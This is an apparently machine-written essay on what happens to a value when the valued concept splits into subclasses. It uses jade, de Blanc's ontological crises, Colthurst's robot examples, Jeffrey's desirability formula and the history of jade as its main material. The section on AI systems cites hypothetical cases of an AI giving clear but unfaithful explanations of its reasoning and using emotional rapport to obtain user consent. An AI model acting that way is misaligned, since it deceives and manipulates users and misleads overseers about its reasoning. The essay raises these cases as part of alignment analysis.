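# Extending a value to every subclass when its concept turns out to be disjunctive

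## What happens to a value when the thing valued turns out to be two things?

Suppose a collector prizes jade. She has bought it for thirty years and would be sorry if the world held less of it. Then a mineralogist tells her that the name covers two minerals. Jadeite is a pyroxene, a silicate of sodium and aluminium. Nephrite is an amphibole, a silicate of calcium and magnesium, often with iron. Her collection hasn't changed, but she can now ask whether she prizes jadeite, nephrite or both, and how much.

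People, legislatures and AI systems can all end up in her position, because they value things under some description, and descriptions change. The simplest answer is that each of the two kinds keeps the old kind's value. Hardly anyone has written about that answer as a rule. Philosophers have argued over whether jade counts as a kind, and a few AI researchers have written about goals whose terms stop matching the world, but neither group has focused on what to do with the value.

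Describing jade as "two minerals" is a simplification. The Gemological Institute of America (GIA) describes it as metamorphic rock made of tiny interlocking crystals, and reports that gemologists now also count some green omphacite, a third mineral, as jade. The definitions use two minerals but don't depend on that number.

### Terms

AI researchers use the word *ontology* to mean the set of things and states an agent uses to describe the world. The collector's old ontology contained jade, quartz and glass. Her new one has jadeite and nephrite in place of jade. A *utility function* assigns each possible state a number for how good it is to the agent. If she rates a year in which she acquires a jade bowl at 10 and a year without one at 0, those two numbers are part of her utility function. Nobody has a complete table of such numbers in their head, but writing the value as a number makes it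 easy to say whether it has changed.

The collector is the *valuer*, the person, institution or system whose value was attached to the concept. The mineralogist's news is a *concept split*, the discovery that what she treated as one kind of thing is two or more kinds. Jadeite and nephrite are the *subclasses*, the kinds into which the old concept divides. "Jade" has turned out to be a *disjunctive concept*, one whose members are "A or B", where A and B lack the common nature that everyone assumed they shared.

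That last definition needs some care, since anything can be described as "A or B". Jaegwon Kim discusses the problem in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), using jade as an analogy for pain, which may rest on different physical mechanisms in different creatures. He imagines that people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found every one green. This seems to be excellent evidence that all jade is green. Then someone checks the records and finds that every piece was jadeite. The evidence about jadeite is as good as before, but there is none about nephrite. Philosophers call a concept *projectible* when facts about some of its members are evidence about the rest. Unlike gold, jade is not projectible on Kim's account, and he calls it a "true disjunctive kind".

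Kim also considers the objection that "emerald" is just as disjunctive, since every emerald is either African or non-African. He replies that emeralds from everywhere are alike in the way that matters for learning about them, and that rewriting the word as an "or" doesn't change that. So the collector's concept of a bowl doesn't split when she learns that some of her bowls weigh more than a kilogram and others less.

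Kim's test concerns what scientists can infer, but a collector may care about something else. The *ground of a value* is the property for which someone values a thing, such as toughness, beauty, origin or rarity. GIA attributes jade's exceptional toughness to its interlocking crystals, which both kinds have, so if she valued jade for its toughness, the split hardly matters. If she loved lavender stones, her ground favours jadeite, since GIA lists lavender among the colours of jadeite but not of nephrite. If she prized jade as a single substance with a single hidden nature, neither mineral has what she valued. She may not know which of these is true of her, because she had little reason to find out while she took jade for one thing.

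### Ontological crises

Peter de Blanc named the general form of this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He describes a programmer who writes a utility function over an ontology that the programmer understands. The agent then learns more about the world and replaces that ontology with a better one. This causes an *ontological crisis*, in which a goal stated in the old ontology may be undefined in the new one, and the agent can't plan towards the goal until somebody or something translates it.

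His example is an agent taught classical physics whose job is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent understands temperature as the movement of atoms. In a quantum ontology, atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly bounded, and perhaps don't appear at all. If the agent is given that ontology, it is no longer obvious which states count as success.

De Blanc finds it unsatisfactory to define the goal over the agent's own sensory inputs, even though these stay the same whatever theory explains them. An agent's builders care about what happens in the world, and a sensory signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent may learn to manipulate. Similarly, if the collector resolved to value whatever looks and feels like jade, she would have to prize any imitation good enough to fool her. GIA notes that people have given the name "jade" to various look-alikes, some of them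 manmade.

De Blanc adds that humans also go through ontological crises. The collector is going through a mild one. In the quantum example, the old goal may have no counterpart in the new description, whereas jade has two. The collector's old goal is still well-defined because she can read "jade" as "jadeite or nephrite". This is roughly de Blanc's own remedy, which maps new states back to old ones. She can still plan, but she can now also choose to care about only one of the minerals, and the old description gives her no basis for that choice.

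### The union rule and its rivals

The *union rule* is the rule that every subclass of a split concept keeps the value the undivided concept had. If a valuer gave the kind K the value v, and K turns out to be A or B, then A has the value v and B has the value v, and the same goes for any further subclasses. The name is a label of convenience and not an established term. (In set theory the union of A and B contains whatever is in either.)

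Eliezer Yudkowsky comes closest to a published statement of the union rule in *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. He imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is disordered kinetic energy. He recommends that when X turns out to consist of Y, one should by default feel about Y as one felt about X, so the species need not despair that the universe contains only moving particles and no warmth. If the species had lumped the heat of chili peppers together with the heat of a fireplace, he writes, it might conclude that there are "two physical kinds of valuable warm things", as the union rule implies. But he allows that the discovery might change how the species feels about peppers and fires, and that it might then be unclear which of the underlying things should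 inherit the value.

His argument isn't enough to establish the union rule. He compares an agent that has erased every feeling about warmth with an agent that values kinetic energy instead. Both are consistent, so a wish for consistency can't decide between them. He therefore appeals to the intuitions of someone still confused, to whom it doesn't seem sensible to end up valuing nothing. That is a decent argument against a collector who stops valuing jade altogether, but not against one who still values jadeite and stops valuing only nephrite, because she still values something.

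The union rule has four rivals.

- Only the typical subclass keeps the value, so a collector who had nearly always handled nephrite goes on prizing nephrite alone.
- The purpose of the value decides, and a subclass keeps the value if it serves that purpose.
- The valuer acts cautiously until the doubt is resolved, and meanwhile does nothing irreversible to either subclass.
- Someone asks the valuer, who rules on each subclass after hearing about the split.

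All four need something that the union rule doesn't: a record of which subclass was typical, a known purpose, time to wait, or a valuer who is still around to answer. The union rule is easy to apply because it needs only the old value and the list of subclasses. For the same reason, it gives the same answer whether or not a subclass has the property that anybody cared about.

Yudkowsky discusses a case that supports looking at why people valued the thing. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had built a theory on which caloric was what made warmth good. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they don't have to find the closest substitute, perhaps electricity. They can return to the liking for warmth they had before the theory. A collector who decided that jade was precious because it was one pure substance could likewise ask what she liked about the stones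 before she had that theory. Her answer may or may not apply to both minerals.

### Three events that look alike

When a valued concept turns out to cover two things, the value can relate to them in at least three ways. The union rule, which extends the value to both, works much better in one of these cases than in the others.

The rule is clearest in the collector's case, where someone discovers a hidden difference among things she already valued and the things themselves haven't changed. If her cabinet holds both minerals, she has lived happily with both, and under the rule she goes on treating each bowl as she did before. Even here, Kim's story about the records has an awkward parallel. If every piece she ever owned was jadeite, her thirty years of satisfaction are evidence only about jadeite, and applying the rule would extend the value to nephrite only because the two minerals share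 a name.

Things are different when people give an old name to something new. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) describe what happened to the concept of death. Doctors once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which was easy to check and went along with everything else people meant by dying, such as permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain. Then medicine advanced, and a patient whose heart had stopped could be walking about the next day. They note that a police AI with the old concept would arrest heart transplant surgeons. They use the term *model splintering* for cases like this, where the world changes and definitions that used to be valid no longer are.

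Each of the old cases of death had both features, the stopped heart and the dying brain, while the new case has only the stopped heart. This differs from jade, where the old cases were a mixture of two sorts. If we treat "stopped heart, dead brain" and "stopped heart, living brain" as the two subclasses of death and apply the union rule, both keep the old badness, and the surgeon would go to jail. Franklin and colleagues recommend extending the concept to preserve as much of its meaning as possible, which is close to letting the purpose decide. That is plainly the better advice in this example, because the valuer had never met the new case and so had made no earlier judgment about it for the union rule to preserve.

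Finally, sometimes a word had two senses all along. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in a passage that *Chinese Jade* reproduces, records that the German *Nierenstein* meant both a stone good for the kidneys and a kidney stone. Someone who treasured the first had no reason to want the second, and no discovery was needed to tell them apart. Applying the union rule to both because they share a name would be a mistake about language.

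A workable test is whether the valuer ever believed that the things were the same. Yudkowsky's example is a case of a hidden difference because he stipulates that his species had lumped the heat of peppers and the heat of fires together. Without that stipulation, it would be a case of one word with two senses, since English speakers call both peppers and fires hot without supposing that they share one property.

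Omphacite shows that the same mineral can be either a discovery or an arrival. According to GIA, some green omphacite matches fine green jadeite in colour and gemological properties, and identifying it requires Raman spectroscopy, an advanced laboratory test. If the collector has owned such a piece for years under the name of jadeite, the laboratory has discovered a hidden difference. If a dealer instead brings her an unfamiliar stone and explains that gemologists now call this kind jade too, a new thing has arrived under the old name. The mineral is the same in both cases, but her earlier valuing included it only in the first.

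### Why AI systems face the question

De Blanc's agent was hypothetical, but the question now arises for language models, which developers train towards certain values and then continue to change. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) notes that adaptation to new tasks often happens after alignment, and finds that it changes different aspects of a model's alignment by different amounts. The study measured drift in behaviour and in internal features, and did not observe a model splitting a concept. But it does establish that models often keep learning after they are trained towards certain values, which makes a split possible because they may then draw distinctions that their trainers did not.

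*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) gives two hypothetical examples of such a distinction. In the first, trainers teach a system to value transparency, by which they mean clear explanations of its reasoning. Later the system becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect its internal processing, so an explanation can be clear without being faithful. The second example is consent. Once a system can build emotional rapport with its users, they still give explicit approval, but to things they would never have approved without the relationship. Spizzirri argues that the original encoding of each value can't separate the two senses because the distinction didn't exist when the trainers encoded it.

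That claim seems a little strong for transparency. People have always been able to give clear but false accounts of their motives. The new capability adds a large supply of explanations that are clear but not faithful, so the example resembles the stopped heart more than jade. The union rule would also do harm here, because a system that gave full value to every clear explanation, faithful or not, would count its own confabulations as successes.

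Developers do have methods for carrying values through later training, and these can settle the matter without anyone meaning to. In *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, the aim takes the form of one quantity to minimise. In simplified notation it is:

$$P + \lambda D - \gamma H$$

P measures how badly the model fits people's current preferences. D, with weight λ, penalises departures from the behaviour of earlier aligned versions. H, an optional term with weight γ, rewards drawing on stored records of past preferences. The survey does not discuss concept splits, but we can infer how the penalty would affect one. Suppose the earlier model treated jadeite and nephrite alike because it couldn't tell them apart. The new model can, but any difference in how it treats them counts as a departure. Unless people's current preferences distinguish between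 the two, the new model does best by continuing to treat them alike. It then behaves as the union rule prescribes, and a larger λ makes that behaviour harder for new evidence to change. This inference depends on the earlier model having treated the two alike, which would need checking.

New preference data could override the penalty, but the sources disagree about how much it would help. Franklin and colleagues think continual learning is essential because a system that retrains during deployment can refine its concepts as the world changes. Spizzirri objects that people express their new preferences in the old vocabulary. A rater who marks an answer as "transparent" doesn't say which of the two kinds of transparency she means. This is an obstacle only until someone notices that the word covers two things. Developers can then ask the rater about each one separately, and her answers will show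 whether she cares about both.

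## What exactly does each subclass receive if all of them keep the old value?

If the collector rates a year with a new jade bowl at 10, the union rule gives 10 to a year with a new jadeite bowl and 10 to a year with a new nephrite bowl. Stated this way, the rule is only a stipulation. To derive it, we could translate the new description of the world back into the old one and read the value off there, which leads to the union rule almost automatically. We could also ask which values for jadeite and nephrite are consistent with having valued jade at 10, but the union rule is only one of infinitely many options that pass this test.

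### Translating new states into old ones

De Blanc works out his translation for finite state models. Such a model has a finite list of hidden states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to its next state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ lists the probability of each next state given the current one. An output matrix A lists the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent has an old model, with matrices T₀ and A₀, and a more accurate new one, with T₁ and A₁. Both models have the same possible actions and sensor readings.

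The old utility function U assigns numbers to old states only. De Blanc therefore looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, and lets each new state take its utility from wherever the map sends it. The map is probabilistic, so it can send one new state partly to one old state and partly to another. The new utility of a state s is then an average of old utilities:

$$U'(s) = \sum_{o} \phi(o \mid s)\, U(o)$$

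Here φ(o | s) is the probability that the map assigns to the old state o, given the new state s.

Choosing φ is the hard part. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states makes no difference. If the models are nearly the same, he wants φ to be nearly a one-to-one matching. He adds a second map from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. He chooses the two maps together so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible.

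To simulate the new model with the old one, the agent translates its new state into old states, applies the old transition matrix, and translates the result back. The outcome should be close to what the new transition matrix predicts. The same should hold with the models swapped, and each model should also reproduce the other's predictions about sensor readings. The best pair of maps makes this total as small as possible:

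$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and it is zero when they are identical. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which makes the matrix sizes wrong. The version here follows his description in words.)

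He tried this on one example. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has utility 1, while every other position has utility 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small steps. It found several local optima, and the best result of ten runs was:

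| New position | Old first | Old second | Old third | Old fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row gives the probabilities with which φ sends one new position to the four old ones. The ends map to the ends, which is unsurprising given that the sensors identify them. The new second position maps to the old second and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle position maps about half to the old second and half to the old third. Applying the old utilities gives 1 to the new right end and 0 to everything else, which is the answer de Blanc thought most intuitive beforehand. (He allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the agent might instead stop one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than it thought.)

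The right end never splits, so the example as he ran it doesn't test the union rule. But if we keep his map and change the agent's goal to standing in the old second position, the new second position would get utility 1 and the new middle position 0.503. A new state that resembles two old ones gets a blend of their values, so the method doesn't always give the full old value to everything that inherits part of an old state.

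De Blanc also observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting information. This is fair for the old positions, each of which comes back as itself at least about 85% of the time. But the new middle position comes back as itself only 27.6% of the time, and is more likely to come back as either one of its neighbours. Something similar happens to jade.

### The smallest jade case

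Suppose the collector's cabinet has room for one piece. In her old model it holds either jade, worth 10, or nothing, worth 0. In the new model it holds nephrite, jadeite or nothing. She can either buy or sell. If she buys, a dealer replaces whatever is in the cabinet with a piece from his stock, which is 90% nephrite and 10% jadeite. If she sells, the cabinet is empty. She can see only whether there is a stone in it.

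Consider the map that sends both minerals to "jade" and sends "nothing" to "nothing". With the new states in the order nephrite, jadeite, nothing, it gives:

$$U' = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 10 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is the union rule, and de Blanc's criterion also selects it. If φ⁻¹ sends "jade" to nephrite with probability 0.9 and to jadeite with probability 0.1, each model simulates the other perfectly and the total is zero, the lowest possible. No other φ achieves this, because a map that sent either mineral partly to "nothing" would sometimes predict an empty cabinet when there is a stone in it. The calculation gives the same result as Yudkowsky's default for warmth without appealing to intuition.

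The proportions of the two minerals appear in φ⁻¹, but the new utilities don't directly depend on φ⁻¹. The collector would get (10, 10) whether the dealer had 90% nephrite or 50%.

A better sensor wouldn't help her. Suppose a test has always been able to tell the minerals apart, but her old model treated its two results as random. The new model predicts the results perfectly, so the total is no longer zero. But the best map still sends both minerals to "jade", because the only alternative is "nothing", and an empty cabinet never produces either result. Even if she strongly preferred the stone the test picks out, the translated utilities would still be equal, because they depend only on old states and her old model had a single state for both stones.

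The result changes if one of the minerals also resembles another state in the old model. Suppose the collector also had a state for quartz, worth 2, and the best map sent nephrite to "jade" with probability 0.8 and to "quartz" with probability 0.2. Nephrite would then be worth 8.4. The union rule is the special case in which every subclass maps entirely to the old kind. This will be common when someone discovers a hidden difference among things that had always looked and behaved alike, since nothing else in the old vocabulary fits them better.

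De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, defines it only for a certain class of models, and says that it is computationally intractable for large ones. The bigger problem for the collector is that he requires the map to depend only on structure, meaning how states follow one another and what readings they produce. Two minerals could be alike in both respects but differ in where they came from, which may have been what she cared about.

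### Colthurst's staircase

Colthurst (2013) accepts de Blanc's question but has two objections to his answer. The smaller one is that an agent shouldn't usually need to construct the map, because evidence strong enough to make a scientist adopt a new ontology tends to show how it relates to the old one. He gives special relativity as an example. This is clearly right about jade, since the mineralogist who tells the collector that there are two minerals also tells her that both are what she has been calling jade.

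His bigger objection is that the translated utility function is well-defined but probably isn't the one the agent wants. He imagines a robot on a line with positions 0 to 9, where each position's value is its number, so the robot wants to get to the high end. It then finds that there are really a hundred positions, 0 to 99, and that each old position covers ten new ones. Translation gives positions 0 to 9 a value of 0, positions 10 to 19 a value of 1, and so on, up to a value of 9 for positions 90 to 99. A robot at position 90 therefore has no reason to go further, although it wanted to reach the end, which is nine positions away.

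Colthurst would prefer something smooth, such as x/10 for position x. To get it in general, he proposes to keep only the average. The new values over each group of ten positions must average to the old value of the position they came from, and within that limit the agent picks the utility function that it considers most plausible in advance. (His own example slightly misses his condition. Under x/10 the first ten positions average 0.45 and not 0, so the formula should be x/10 − 0.45. The error makes no practical difference, since subtracting the same number everywhere doesn't change what the robot prefers.)

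Colthurst attributes the greater plausibility of some utility functions to *meta-preferences*, preferences about what one's preferences should be like, though he admits that this is only a name. He suggests three. Smooth functions are better than jagged ones, so states that the agent can easily move between should have similar values. Functions should respect any symmetry in how the agent's actions work. Functions that a short, fast program can compute are better than complicated ones.

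A reader points out in a comment below Colthurst's post that de Blanc's map is probabilistic. As the robot moves along the line, the probabilities can shift gradually from one old position to the next, so the values rise gradually too. The middle of the corridor shows that this can happen. But the reader doesn't work out which map de Blanc's criterion would choose for the longer line, so translation could still produce a staircase there. The point also doesn't help with jade, because both minerals map entirely to the same old state and there is no neighbouring state to blend in.

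Equal values for jadeite and nephrite don't seem to be a staircase in Colthurst's sense, where the translation flattens a difference that ought to be there. On the line, the old values already sloped upwards, so it is natural to continue the slope inside each group, but the collector's old values contain no slope from nephrite to jadeite. If anything, Colthurst's meta-preferences favour equal values, because one number is simpler than two and, if the dealer's stock were half and half, swapping the minerals would leave everything else in the model unchanged. So his proposal may well lead to the union rule, but only because of these particular meta-preferences. A designer who also wanted the robot to favour rare things would get a different answer.

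Colthurst illustrates how much depends on the designer with a robot that is risk-averse about one resource and then discovers another it knew nothing about. Only its meta-preferences and what it learns about exchanging one resource for the other can make it risk-averse about the new one. He thinks there is no predetermined right answer, but a designer who hasn't considered the matter may get a robot that behaves unexpectedly.

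### What the old value allows

Colthurst's average is unweighted: each new position counts equally. For jade this seems wrong, since the collector was much more likely to get nephrite. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) has the standard formula for the weighted version. As the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe his framework, an agent has both a degree of belief and a degree of desire towards every proposition. So "I get jadeite or nephrite" has a desirability of its own, and for two propositions A and B that can't both be true, it is:

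$$\mathrm{des}(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,\mathrm{des}(A) + P(B)\,\mathrm{des}(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

P is probability and des is desirability. Under the formula, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of the desirabilities of A and B, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose that a new piece of jade is nephrite with probability 0.9 and jadeite with probability 0.1, and that jade is still worth 10. If nephrite is worth n and jadeite is worth j, then 0.9n + 0.1j = 10. This is the *averaging condition*, which requires the average of the subclass values, weighted by the probability of each subclass, to equal the old value. The table compares this weighted average with Colthurst's unweighted average for several pairs of values.

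| Nephrite | Jadeite | Weighted average (90/10) | Unweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 9 | 19 | 10 | 14 |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| 11 | 9 | 10.8 | 10 |

The first four pairs satisfy the averaging condition, as does any other pair with j = 100 − 9n. The collector who values the minerals at (0, 100) cares only about jadeite, and her old 10 was the value of a one-in-ten chance of getting it. The collector at (10, 10) would also have said that jade was worth 10, so we can't select the union rule from the old value alone.

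An advantage of the union rule over the other pairs is that it works for any mix of the two minerals. If both are worth 10, the average is always 10, whereas (11, 1) averages 10 only at 90/10 and fails if the mix later changes. A collector who has no idea how common each mineral is can therefore be sure of satisfying the averaging condition only by following the union rule. That makes equal values the safe choice when she doesn't know the proportions, but she may still find on reflection that she loves one of the stones and not the other.

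De Blanc's method also limits how high the new values can be. Every value that his map produces is an average of old values, so nothing in the new ontology can be worth more than the best thing in the old one. If jade at 10 was the best thing, neither mineral can exceed 10, and the averaging condition then forces both to equal 10. This apparent proof of the union rule depends on the ceiling, which comes from translating everything into the old vocabulary, and it is hard to see why a collector should accept that ceiling. If she learns that a tenth of her jade is the part that thrilled her, she has a good reason to rate that part above the old average.

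More information about the past would narrow the range. If she remembers how much she enjoyed each bowl, and the mineralogist tells her which kind of stone each one is, she can compare the two groups. Equal enjoyment would support (10, 10), and a large gap would support a different pair. Her reactions to individual stones would then select the pair, using detail that was lost when they were averaged into the single number 10.

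### Do the rules for belief carry over to value?

Jeffrey's formula relates an agent's attitudes at one time. After the split, the value the collector gives to jade has to be the weighted average of the values she gives to the two minerals, but it doesn't have to equal the value she gave to jade before. She could decide that both minerals are worth 5 and revise jade to 5 without violating the formula. The averaging condition therefore depends on the further assumption that discovering the split leaves the value of jade as a whole unchanged.

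Is there a general principle behind that assumption? The closest thing is in the literature on growing awareness, which studies how a rational person's *credences*, or degrees of belief, should change when she thinks of possibilities that had never occurred to her. Its best-known proposal comes from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, who call it *reverse Bayesianism*. The new possibilities may take some probability away from the old ones, but the ratios between the old ones should stay as they were:

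$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)}$$

P is the person's credence before her awareness grows, and P⁺ is her credence afterwards. A and B are mutually exclusive old propositions, both with nonzero probability under P.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways for awareness to grow. In *expansion*, someone thinks of a possibility outside all those she had considered. In *refinement*, an old possibility divides into finer ones, as happens with jade. They argue that reverse Bayesianism fails for both. Nineteenth-century physicists had never considered special relativity, and once Einstein brought it to their attention, their relative confidence in older claims about the speed of light changed. In another example, you see your partner, who said she'd be working late, entering your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having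 an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. An affair now seems less likely relative to their just being warm friends.

Their example of refinement is a trip to the cinema. You know the film will be in French or German and will be a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to you that the language could be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. You end up more confident than before that the film is a thriller, although you only divided the old possibilities more finely.

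The example shows that a new distinction can carry information about old categories. The same could presumably happen with values. A collector who learns that jade is two minerals may also realize that she liked it because she thought it was a single pure substance, and so value jade as a whole less than before. If so, rationality doesn't require the assumption behind the averaging condition, though the assumption will often hold.

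Anna Mahtani raises a more fundamental objection in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, using two cases with the same formal structure. In one, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who lives with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You assign probability 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob, and so 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then you realize there may be another tenant. Reverse Bayesianism would keep "Bob" and "a tenant" equally likely, which leaves no probability for the other tenant. The sensible response is to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely and let "a tenant" become more likely than "the landlord".

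With a fair coin, you give 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, and you think the tails side always has a lion on it. You then learn that some coins have Stonehenge there instead. This time the broad category, tails, should keep its probability of 0.5, and the lion should lose some of its share to Stonehenge. Mahtani concludes that no purely formal rule can get both cases right. She thinks they differ in the attitude you already had to the possibility you weren't consciously considering, which would show in how surprised you'd be to learn that it was true.

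If nearly all the jade the collector ever handled was nephrite, she faces a parallel question about whether to keep the value of jade in general or the value of nephrite. She couldn't keep both if these were probabilities, because the probabilities of nephrite and jadeite add up to that of jade, so jadeite would be left with zero. But values average, so she can keep both as long as jadeite gets the same value. If jade in general and nephrite are both still worth 10, jadeite must be worth 10 too. The union rule therefore follows from refusing to change anything. Mahtani's cases give us reason not to assume that everything should stay fixed. They also suggest looking for an answer in how the collector would have reacted to jadeite if someone had described it to her before the split.

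Other work on awareness is even less constraining. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, imagines someone who has a credence of one third in each of three possibilities, that a friend is liberal, centrist or conservative. She then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. With no information about how common any of these views is, she might reasonably give a quarter to each of the four, which raises her credence in "liberal" from a third to a half. Pettigrew also takes six arguments for the standard rule on learning from evidence and applies them to growing awareness. Some of them then permit any new credences, while others impose constraints he finds implausibly strict.

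His example is relevant to the weights in Jeffrey's formula. A collector who knows nothing about how common the minerals are might give each a weight of one half once she hears that there are two. In that case Colthurst's unweighted average equals Jeffrey's weighted average.

All these rules govern belief. Steele and Stefánsson say in their book that they take an agent's basic values or ends as given and leave the analysis of them to others. Their section on preferences discusses a problem close to the collector's, but not the same one. They argue that if you predict that the only change between now and some later time will be that you become aware of more, you shouldn't predict that you will rank two actions differently then. Someone who violates this would pay to stop her better-informed self from choosing freely, which seems irrational when all that has changed is that she has learned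 something.

The principle would apply to a collector who suspects there is something she doesn't know about jade. If she expects that finding out would put her off buying it, she has a reason to stop buying it today. But the principle concerns how actions rank before the discovery, and it doesn't settle what jadeite and nephrite are each worth afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson do mention stable values for coarse outcomes when they discuss practical planning near the end of the book, but they describe them as something a well-prepared decision-maker would hope for, which is much weaker than a rule.

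### One natural successor or several

Franklin and colleagues use the term *model splintering* for what happened to the concept of death. It has a formal version that depends on past cases as well as on a single old number. This version concerns a *reward function*, which scores situations much as a utility function does. A refined model describes every situation that the old model covered in more detail, and forgetting the extra detail gives back the old description. A new reward function counts as a successor to the old one if the two agree on every situation that has an old counterpart.

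Many functions pass this test, including silly ones, such as one that rewards all jade except a particular bowl that will arrive next year. The definition is therefore limited to natural successors, which are simple to state in the new model's terms. If there is only one, or if they all give practically the same rewards, the reward function has survived the refinement. If there are several and they give meaningfully different rewards, it has splintered.

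For the collector, the outcome depends on what was in her cabinet. Suppose it held both minerals and she valued every piece at 10. "Value jadeite only" changes the value she gave the nephrite bowls, so it isn't a successor. "Value both" is a successor, and the union rule follows. Suppose instead that every piece was jadeite, as in Kim's story about the records. If we count only situations that came up, "value jadeite" and "value both" give the same value to every bowl she has owned, and both are simple to state. They differ on the first nephrite bowl she encounters, so her values have splintered. If she will never encounter one, the difference has no consequences and she can ignore it.

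This seems a better guide than the old number alone, but it has two weaknesses. "Natural" and "practically the same" are matters of degree, so somebody has to set the thresholds. The definition also treats every old valuation as correct, so it can't account for the collector who values only jadeite and would say she had been wrong about the nephrite bowls. It reaches the union rule in the mixed cabinet by assuming that she should keep valuing what she used to value.

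Even when natural successors disagree, it may not matter which is right. Suppose the collector thinks "value jadeite" and "value both" are equally likely to be correct, and each assigns a value of 10 to whatever it covers. If she can buy jadeite, she gets 10 under both and doesn't need to decide between them. But suppose the two equally likely candidates are "value jadeite" and "value nephrite", and she can buy only one piece. Either piece has an expected value of 5, but she would get 10 if she knew which candidate was right, so she has a good reason to find out before she buys.

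## What happened to jade once jadeite and nephrite were told apart?

Chinese buyers had known nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite reached them in any quantity. By the time a chemist in Paris distinguished the two minerals in 1863, green jadeite already had its own Chinese name and was more sought after than nephrite. Philosophers often tell the story differently, as one treasured stone that chemical analysis showed to be two.

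### Nephrite first, jadeite much later

*Understanding Chinese jade in a world context* (Barnes 2018) reports that people in north-eastern China were making slit earrings out of nephrite by about 6000 BC. Workers can't chip nephrite into shape like flint, so they have to grind it down slowly with abrasives. Barnes, an archaeologist, argues that this labour added to its value until only the elite could obtain it. Archaeologists interpret the jade-filled graves of the Hongshan culture (4500–2800 BC) as those of an emerging elite. Much later, kings granted jades to nobles as signs of rank, and mourners buried aristocrats in jade masks and eventually in whole suits of jade.

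Barnes describes a study in which the geoarchaeologists Wen Guang and Jing Zhichun analysed 268 Neolithic objects that excavation reports had listed as jade. Of these, 204 (76%) were nephrite, and the rest came from 21 other rocks and minerals. Archaeologists supplied the label, so the figures don't show what Neolithic people called these stones. But every ornament from the earliest north-eastern sites was nephrite, and Wen and Jing concluded that people there could already tell it from other stones, thousands of years before anyone could analyse it. Later reports of chalcedony and talc ornaments weaken that claim a little.

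The most famous nephrite comes from the rivers around Hetian (Khotan), in what is now Xinjiang. According to *Broken Bangle*, a history of jade's names by Liu, Hughes and colleagues (2025), people began collecting it there roughly 3,000 years ago, and its near-white "mutton fat" colour became the standard for other jades.

Jadeite has an equally long history elsewhere. People in Japan knew it by the sixth millennium BC, and a curved jadeite bead later became one of the three imperial insignia. In Mesoamerica the Olmecs treasured it as early as 1800 BC, and Nahuatl speakers later called it *chalchihuitl*, after the green plumage of the quetzal bird. As far as anyone knows, the Chinese love of nephrite influenced neither tradition.

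China got its jadeite from Burma, now Myanmar. Barnes dates the discovery of the Burmese stone to the thirteenth century and says that small amounts reached China, but that commercial imports began only after 1784. According to Liu and colleagues, the Qianlong emperor saw samples of a bright green stone, demanded to know where it came from, and sent a series of armies between 1765 and 1790 to seize the mines. The armies failed, and the two sides eventually agreed that Chinese traders could camp on the plains at Mogaung, where Kachin traders would bring them jade from the hills.

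The emperor's motive is doubtful, because historians usually attribute the Sino-Burmese war of the 1760s to rivalry over the border states. *Burmese Jade* (2000), an article by Richard Hughes and colleagues, notes that virtually every English-language account of the trade's early history depends on one 1888 report by a Mr. Warry of the Chinese Consular Service. The eighteenth century is a fairly safe date for the start of regular trade, but 1784 is less certain.

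### How Europe got the word, and what Damour found

In Europe the order was reversed, and the word "jade" applied to jadeite first. In the sixteenth century the Spanish found people in Mexico and Central America wearing beads of chalchihuitl. They thought the stone was a kidney remedy and called it *piedra de la yjada*, "stone of the flank", which became *jade* in French. Some writers say that the Aztecs told them about the cure, but Liu and colleagues looked for direct evidence of this and found none. In 1633 the French writer Voiture, whose friend had sent him a piece hoping it would cure him, wrote that he would have to look for a more solid remedy.

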